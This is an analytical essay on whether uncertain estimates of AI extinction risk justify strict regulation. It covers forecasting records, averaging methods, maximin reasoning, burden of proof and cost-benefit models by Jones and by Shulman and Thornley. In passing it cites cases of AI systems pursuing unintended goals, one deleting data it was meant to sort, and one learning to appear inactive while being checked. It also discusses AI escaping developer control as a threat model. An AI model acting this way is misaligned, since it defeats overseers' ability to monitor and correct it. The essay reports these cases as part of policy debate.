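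Officials do set numerical limits on narrower nuclear dangers. Since 1968 the American military has required that a warhead in normal storage have less than a 1 in a billion chance of detonating by accident during its lifetime. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts how Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, developed early methods of judging the risks of nuclear power while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Governments that wanted reactors to be extremely safe were also building weapons that could destroy whole countries. Anyone who argues from what governments do has to consider those weapons as well as the reactors.

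Dangerous biological research has been strictly controlled at times, but without a numerical limit on risk. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they complied although many doubted the danger. A conference in California the following year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines and ruled out the riskiest experiments. Berg later recalled that committee members believed there was little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". From 2014 to 2017 the United States suspended funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then resumed it with case-by-case reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until officials had written a stricter policy.

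The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent here for strictly controlling an unlikely danger that nobody can measure. But it was short, and the scientists imposed it on themselves. They also relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, which is harder to do with AI if each new model is more capable than the last.

Defenders of a strict limit reply that nuclear arsenals reflect failed policy, not a level of risk anyone endorses. Governments have signed treaties to reduce these weapons and ban biological ones, which would be odd if they considered the danger acceptable. They keep their arsenals mainly because none wants to disarm alone. Kent raised a similar objection to the asteroid test, asking why one distressingly high risk should justify adding another that people could easily avoid.

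That reply is convincing about what governments ought to accept, but it means that ordinary practice alone no longer justifies strict control of AI. The justification now depends on applying the principles behind reactor and dam safety more consistently than governments have applied them to their own weapons. The reason they have failed to do so may also apply to AI. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies also want to "disarm", but that none of them can do it alone.

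## Whether the estimates are good enough to regulate on

A 1% chance of AI catastrophe exceeds many of the limits that regulators apply elsewhere, but nobody has measured that 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They say that a state that restricts people must be able to explain why, and that nobody can adequately explain where these probabilities come from.

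### What a probability can rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past frequency. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the answer by 20%. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory of how something works. Asteroid forecasts use both. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, which is all that remains when there are no frequencies or theory to use.

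Estimates of extinction from AI rest on judgment. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Few participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used anything like a quantitative model, so their answers varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero.

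Part of the objection is that a state cannot legitimately limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also denies that human extinction from AI lacks precedents, because a forecaster can divide it into steps that have them, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. Machines already beat people at chess, Go and many exams. AI systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

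Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives this century, a 10% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone:

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

A pessimist might choose 90%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 18%. An optimist might choose 30%, 2% and 5%, which multiply to 0.03%. The results differ by a factor of 600, although an informed person could defend each input. Dam engineers also multiply probabilities, but for some of the steps they have failure rates from thousands of dam-years. Tokson's precedents make an AI catastrophe credible but don't narrow the range of probability estimates much.

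Tokson also relies too heavily on the survey of AI researchers. He writes that a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. The median answer was 10% for only one version of the question and 5% for the others.

### What the forecasters' records show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is no reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate of extinction risk, because a habit of overestimating rare events hardly shows in the record. They imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

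Much of that difficulty comes from the set-up. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and luck can hide the difference in skill between two forecasters when they answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and about 1,000 would be enough if every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Detecting gross exaggeration would take fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Testing forecasters on rare events is therefore feasible, but one who does well on coups and earthquakes could still be badly wrong about AI.

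The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
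|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the median superforecaster had expected and about a sixtieth of what the median expert had. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended current trends.

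These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own judgments. They wrote that the superforecasters' extinction estimates deserved weight if any did, because trained forecasters had outperformed subject experts in earlier research. But the experts did better than the superforecasters at forecasting AI, though still badly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on the long-term risks. The record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the experts' median of 3% for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of discussion, with money on offer for persuading others, had not settled the disagreement either. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

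Newer evidence on AI progress is consistent with the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities.

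An estimate of extinction risk depends on both how soon very capable AI arrives and what it does afterwards. The track records are evidence only about the first. If recent progress convinced the superforecasters that AI able to replace all human labour was coming by 2070, the reasoning in their follow-up survey implies that they would put the chance of extinction alone at about 1%, more than four times their overall estimate. They could still be wrong by a large factor about how dangerous that AI would be, and no forecast that has come due tests that judgment.

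AI forecasters don't yet solve the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on less conventional questions, and human extinction is among the least conventional.

### Averaging estimates that differ a thousandfold

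Suppose a government receives estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 10% for the chance of a catastrophe and has no reason to prefer any of them. The ordinary average is

(0.01% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.67%.

The highest estimate accounts for more than 90% of that total. If the lowest fell to zero, the average would barely change, but without the highest, it would drop to about 0.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to one person who is unsure. A sceptic who is 90% confident that the true figure is 0.01%, but allows a 10% chance that it is 10%, should put the overall probability at

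0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.009%.

To put the risk below 1%, a sceptic therefore has to be more than 90% sure that the high estimates are wrong.

Alex Bates objects to this use of averages in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI. When several steps are each uncertain by orders of magnitude, most combinations produce a low risk and a few produce a very high one, so Bates considers the mean misleading. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

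One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root:

(0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46%.

This is an eighth of the ordinary average. In an online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author defended a version of this method that uses odds instead of probabilities, but granted that there was a reasonable argument for ordinary averages too. The geometric mean is as sensitive to low estimates as the ordinary average is to high ones. If the lowest estimate were one in a million, the result would fall to 0.1%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

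The ordinary average is the better choice for a decision about how many lives a policy would save, because it weights each estimate by the chance that it is correct. But a government needs evidence for the weights it chooses. If it gives every estimate equal weight, anyone can raise the official risk by supplying a large number. In the example with three estimates, giving the 10% figure a weight of about 5% and dividing the rest equally between the other two would bring the average below 1%. The evidence on track records does not show whether 5% or a third is the right weight for the 10% figure.

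### Whether 1% is a case of Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a philosophical thought experiment about how a large number can dominate a calculation. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to reward you tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who always chooses the option with the higher expected value can therefore be exploited this way repeatedly.

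The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in arguments that count everyone who might ever live. Extinction would then be such an enormous loss that even a minute chance of it would outrank every other problem.

A 1% chance is not tiny in this sense. Spread over the years to 2100, it is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, slightly above the level at which American engineers want to make a dam safer. The argument also doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 8 million if the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, perhaps even stopping AI development. That is why they think it matters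 so much that no sound method produced the figure.

Unlike Pascal's mugger, who offers no evidence and has an obvious reason to lie, AI researchers have at least some evidence, such as the case Tokson cites of a system that learned to appear inactive when researchers were checking it. Even the superforecasters, the less worried group, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. The comparison fits better when someone concedes that the probability is too small for any evidence to distinguish from zero, but relies on trillions of future lives to justify regulation.

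### Deciding by the worst case

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, shares much of the doubt about the numbers but does not think the lack of a reliable probability by itself rules out regulation. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sees no basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people know what could happen but cannot say how likely it is. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures can still be reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

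One way to decide without probabilities is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible. AI seems to meet most of these conditions, but Sunstein doubts that people care little about what they would give up, since eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He therefore recommends asking how much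 worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people would lose by choosing the cautious option.

The first two rows of the table use Sunstein's numbers, and the second sets a ban at zero. The numbers in the AI rows are invented.

| Choice | Cautious option, best and worst | Permissive option, best and worst | What maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstract options | 10 and −5 | 15 and −6 | Cautious |
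| Ban or allow a technology ($ million a year) | 0 and 0 | 2,000 and −10 | Ban |
| Strict or light AI rules, if strict rules prevent catastrophe | 60 and −20 | 100 and −1,000 | Strict |
| Strict or light AI rules, if strict rules could also lead to catastrophe | 60 and −1,000 | 100 and −1,000 | A tie |

In the second row, following maximin means giving up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a possible loss of $10 million, which few people would do. Maximin is attractive in cases like the third row. In the fourth, the worst cases are equal, so maximin gives no guidance, but light rules have the better best case, which is a reason to choose them.

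The last row gives the main objection to reasoning from the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that confining powerful AI to a few companies would probably make catastrophe more likely. If many services depended on the same model, an attacker who found one weakness could attack them all. Fewer outside researchers could study the dangers, and governments that relied on keeping AI scarce might neglect the other defences they would need if someone stole a model. Strict rules could also delay an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. Sunstein made the more general argument in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every course of action carries some risk, so a regulator who took precautions against all risks would have to forbid everything, including doing nothing.

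But the claim that restrictions would backfire is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the 2024 essay. In that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies would raise it. A fair comparison requires judging whether catastrophe is more likely with strict rules or without them, and maximin cannot be used to judge this because it ignores likelihood.

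Tokson relies on both maximin and estimates from precedents, which fit together awkwardly. Maximin is most attractive when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but Tokson argues that experts can estimate them roughly. He also cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as areas where policymakers acted without precise numbers. Those examples show that governments have regulated despite uncertainty, but not that every precaution was wise. Sunstein observes that the old worst-case arguments against nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date.

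Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulators, with four exceptions. In the first two, cost-benefit analysis could justify eliminating the worst outcome anyway, because it is fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance matters. The third is where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and the fourth is Knightian uncertainty. Even then, a society that faced 1,000 possible catastrophes and spent heavily on eliminating the first few could have nothing left for serious, almost certain dangers.

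But regulators usually know something about the odds. As an example of partial knowledge, Sunstein imagines a catastrophe with a probability between 1% and 5%, which is also the range many AI sceptics accept. A regulator who trusts that range doesn't need maximin. If a rule would be worth its cost at 1%, and a higher risk would only make it more valuable, then it is worth adopting anywhere in that range. This is the most defensible use of the low estimates, because it only requires the risk to be at least 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute even that, since they think the superforecasters' estimates could be far too high.

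### Who should carry the burden of proof

When the evidence is this weak, it matters who has to produce more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, and they expect that person to address several reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. Some scoring rules also penalize forecasters infinitely for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err high.

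They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because campaigners for strict rules rely on high estimates. That seems too one-sided. If a government allows a dangerous activity because it trusts a low estimate, it exposes the public to the consequences, so low estimates need as much scrutiny as high ones. Todd's results also show that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, which is evidence of a bias toward low estimates on at least one part of the question.

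*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) does not rule out precaution, but it calls for a stronger justification for rules that act before any harm has occurred. The justification must be stronger still if a rule restricts companies for harm that other people would do, or if officials impose it by emergency powers instead of ordinary legislation. The paper prefers making society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software.

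Resilience is a good defence against criminals who misuse AI, since measures such as DNA screening work wherever the criminals got their help. It is a weaker defence against a system that escapes its developer's control. In that case the developer built the system that does the harm, so regulating the developer no longer punishes a bystander. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to invalidate today's assumptions about its limits. If that is right, defences designed around those limits could fail when people most need them.

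The principle about beliefs that reasonable people can reject also applies to the belief that the next frontier model is safe. A reasonable person can reject that belief, yet cannot opt out of the danger if it is false. Existing law varies in who bears the burden of proof. The American benzene ruling made the regulator show a significant risk before tightening a limit, whereas drug law makes the company show that its product's benefits outweigh its harms.

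A sensible division would borrow from both, first requiring the government to show that the danger is credible. That is a much lower standard than measuring the danger, and the surveys and recorded failures of AI systems probably meet it. The developer would then have to show that a particular model is safe enough for its intended use. Stricter rules should also require stronger evidence from the government, and a ban would need much better evidence than a survey median. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help whatever the true risk is.

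Developers also control most of the relevant evidence, because they have the unreleased models and the training records. If the whole burden of proof stayed with the government, a company could improve its legal position by not looking for dangers.

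## Weighing the risk against AI's benefits and the cost of rules

A government whose working estimate of the risk is 1% still has to decide how much to give up to lower it. American agencies usually make such decisions with cost-benefit analysis, using the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now puts that value at $14.2 million.

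### What a smaller risk is worth

In a country of 340 million people, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. In money, the expected loss is

340,000,000 × 0.01 × $14.2 million ≈ $48 trillion,

or more than a year and a half of American output. No rule would remove the whole risk, though, so this is not what regulation is worth. Rules that cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would be worth $4.8 trillion. Rules that merely moved the same work to another country would be worth nothing, whatever the risk was at the start. Halving a 1% risk is worth ten times as much as cutting a 5% risk by a hundredth. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, all these values are a tenth as large.

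The calculation also works backwards, from the cost of a set of rules to the reduction that would pay for it.

| Total cost of the rules | Reduction needed, in percentage points | Share of a 1% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| $100 billion | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2 | 21% |

American analysts have generally discounted future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, so benefits that arrive later count for less. If the danger is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the $4.8 trillion shrinks to about $2 trillion at 3% and $1 trillion at 7%. It shrinks much less if the danger falls mostly in the next ten years.

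The same rules might also prevent smaller disasters, which forecasters consider far more likely. The insurance exercise that Carpenter and colleagues proposed could provide estimates of the damage from those disasters, but it would help less with extinction because there would be no survivors to make claims.

### The case without future generations

Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live when they argue for preventing extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why this argument is a poor basis for policy in a democracy. Many voters don't think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. Shulman and Thornley therefore make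 their case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only American lives.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. At that level of risk, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

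Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if only those people are counted.

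The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit today's evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a personal judgement, much like the answers to the surveys of AI researchers. But the AI part of the package costs at most about $10 billion, so on their most cautious assumptions it would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by only 1 in 65,000.

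This falls far short of a case for strict regulation, because most of the package is spending on defences against disease, and none of it requires a company to obtain a licence or stop a project. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive people of cures and useful products. They also consider a $1 trillion measure that would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, America should not fund it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost should. The same reasoning favours international AI rules over national ones, since each country benefits from the lower risk but pays only part of the cost.

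### Whether the price of a life works at this scale

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. In the United States, they mostly use the extra pay people receive for dangerous work. A value of $14.2 million means that the average person would give up $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. To avoid a 1% chance, the same person would not necessarily pay, or be able to pay, $142,000, which is well above the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. At $14.2 million each, all American lives together are worth about 170 times the country's annual output.

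The $48 trillion figure is therefore a poor estimate of what Americans could pay. The objection is weaker against the $4.8 trillion figure, because a reduction from 1% to 0.9% is only ten times the usual increment and would cost each person $14,200.

The figure could also be too low. It reflects what people pay for their own safety when their families and country would survive them, so it leaves out the extra loss when a whole society dies at once.

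The case is weaker when benefits are valued per year of healthy life, as health economists often do. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points a decade from now is worth about $412 billion, barely more than their package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it would be worth half that, less than the full package costs. They consider that threshold outdated and think many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost. The choice of valuation hardly matters for a few billion dollars of safety research, but it could decide whether rules that cost hundreds of billions are justified.

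### How much risk faster growth could justify

Rules that delay AI also delay its benefits, as slow drug approval does. Suppose a more capable AI would lower the American death rate by a tenth. About 3 million Americans die each year, so a year's delay would cost roughly 300,000 lives. To save as many, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, or nearly a tenth of a 1% risk. (Counting years of life would be kinder to the delay, since most people who die in a normal year are old.)

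Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied this trade-off in more detail. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of American life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption, and people should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the cost is 6% and they should continue. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. They should stop when it reaches 10.

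How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare a person gets from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2 or more, welfare can never exceed the ceiling ū, however rich people become. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people whose γ is 1 should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. People whose γ is 2 should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

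A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Either everyone dies at the start, or growth speeds up for good. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if everyone survives).

The case of γ = 2 is simple enough to work by hand. Set today's consumption at 1. The ceiling is then 7, and people today fall short of it by 1. Jones assumes a 1% rate of discounting, a 1% death rate and 2% growth without AI. Lifetime welfare is the ceiling minus the shortfall, each divided by the rate at which it fades:

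without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342

The acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. Growth can only shrink the shortfall, which is small to begin with. If AI also halves the death rate, people enjoy the large first term for longer:

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458

and the acceptable risk jumps to 29%. Jones also tries an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

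| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, which is a lot to expect. But even a 10% cut in the death rate raises the acceptable risk in the worked example from 4.9% to 9.7%.

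These results count against the argument from other industries. A 1% chance of extinction would be worth taking in every case in the table, though it is far above most of the limits for reactors and dams. A 5% chance would be too high if γ is 2 and AI brings only 10% growth, but acceptable if AI also makes lives much longer. Someone who wants to forbid a 1% risk on cost-benefit grounds has to expect smaller benefits than Jones assumes, or give more weight to extinction than to the same number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people would give extinction this extra weight.

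The models also average over people who would choose differently, even though they would all face the same risk, whoever made the decision. In the first model, with γ = 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%.

Giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution either. If AI makes people infinitely rich but does not lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as Jones discounts the future less. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90%, partly because longer lives mean a larger population in the model. Few voters would accept a 90% chance of extinction for that reason. The result is a stronger reason to doubt this way of adding up welfare than to accept the risk.

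### The option of waiting

Jones compares using AI now with never using it, although he notes that delay might be better if it let people lower the risk. An online extension of his work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of pausing for safety research. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

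Jones's second model gives a rough estimate of how high the risk must be to justify delaying AI. If γ is 2 and a ten-year delay would cut the risk to 0.5%, the delay is worthwhile when the present risk is above about 2%, assuming AI would bring only faster growth. If AI would also halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, the present risk would have to be above about 6%. A person who puts the risk at 5% should therefore favour the delay in the first case and narrowly oppose it in the second. New treatments need trials, so the medical benefits would probably arrive more slowly than the second case assumes, and less would be lost by waiting.

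Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argued more firmly against stopping AI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits, and that they care a great deal. His team had looked for ways AI could kill every human and ruled out nuclear war because too many people live too far apart. They thought AI might succeed with a combination of engineered germs, if it could also reach communities that isolated themselves, or with a few hundred megatons of unusually powerful greenhouse gases. Both methods would be extremely hard to carry out and could not happen by accident.

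Vermeer's claim about benefits is too strong. In Jones's model, a person with a γ of 3 values wealth but should not accept a 3% chance of extinction even for an infinite amount of it. Vermeer's team also excluded any disaster that leaves survivors. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would not count, because more than 800,000 would survive, but a cost-benefit analyst would consider it almost exactly as bad as extinction. Vermeer opposed a shutdown but not safety measures, and he supported AI safety research partly because it would also reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur.

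### Paying to make AI safer

Most proposals for regulation fall between a shutdown and doing nothing, so a more practical question is how much to spend on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, though Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount to give up.

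In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives about ten years later. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life / yearly consumption),

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones values remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

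In his full calculation, he assumes that half of a 1% risk cannot be reduced, and that spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This leaves out the welfare of future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population would raise the best level of spending to 29.5%.

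| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the controllable risk, not half | 7.2% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the optimal spending on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar would reduce the risk too little, either because the risk is very small or because money barely affects it. If the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective as in the main case, people should spend nothing.

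The large percentages depend on how effectively spending reduces risk, and Jones has no data on that. For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, while Shulman and Thornley thought that AI safety and governance might need up to $10 billion over a decade. These figures need not conflict, because the first is what a large reduction in risk would be worth to people and the second is what safety workers could plausibly use. Jones's percentages are better read as an upper limit on the cost of good rules than as a budget. Economic output lost to delays would count towards that limit, as lost activity did in the pandemic.

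Jones's two papers are consistent with each other. People might reasonably accept a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI if the only alternative were to give it up forever, and still pay a lot to cut that risk to 0.7% first. The second finding supports regulation that reduces the risk, but it would support a long pause only if the pause reduced the risk more than cheaper measures could.

### What Australians say they would accept

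Economists infer most of these values from what people pay and earn. Researchers at the University of Queensland asked people directly in a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology.

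When asked to choose, 74% of respondents worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Nine in ten said they would trust AI more if there were safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Privacy was the most common barrier to using AI, at 57%, followed by distrust of AI companies, at 32%.

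Other questions offered explicit trade-offs. Eighty percent of respondents supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, about 4,000 times the 150 annual deaths he gives for commercial flights.

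The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament produce almost the same numbers. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and a further 1.75% chance of a lesser catastrophe. Suppose the lesser one kills a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the minimum under the tournament's definition. Expected deaths are then

0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 0.8 billion ≈ 44 million,

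or about 590,000 a year for 75 years. The AI experts' medians give about 4.2 million a year, which is 28,000 times 150.

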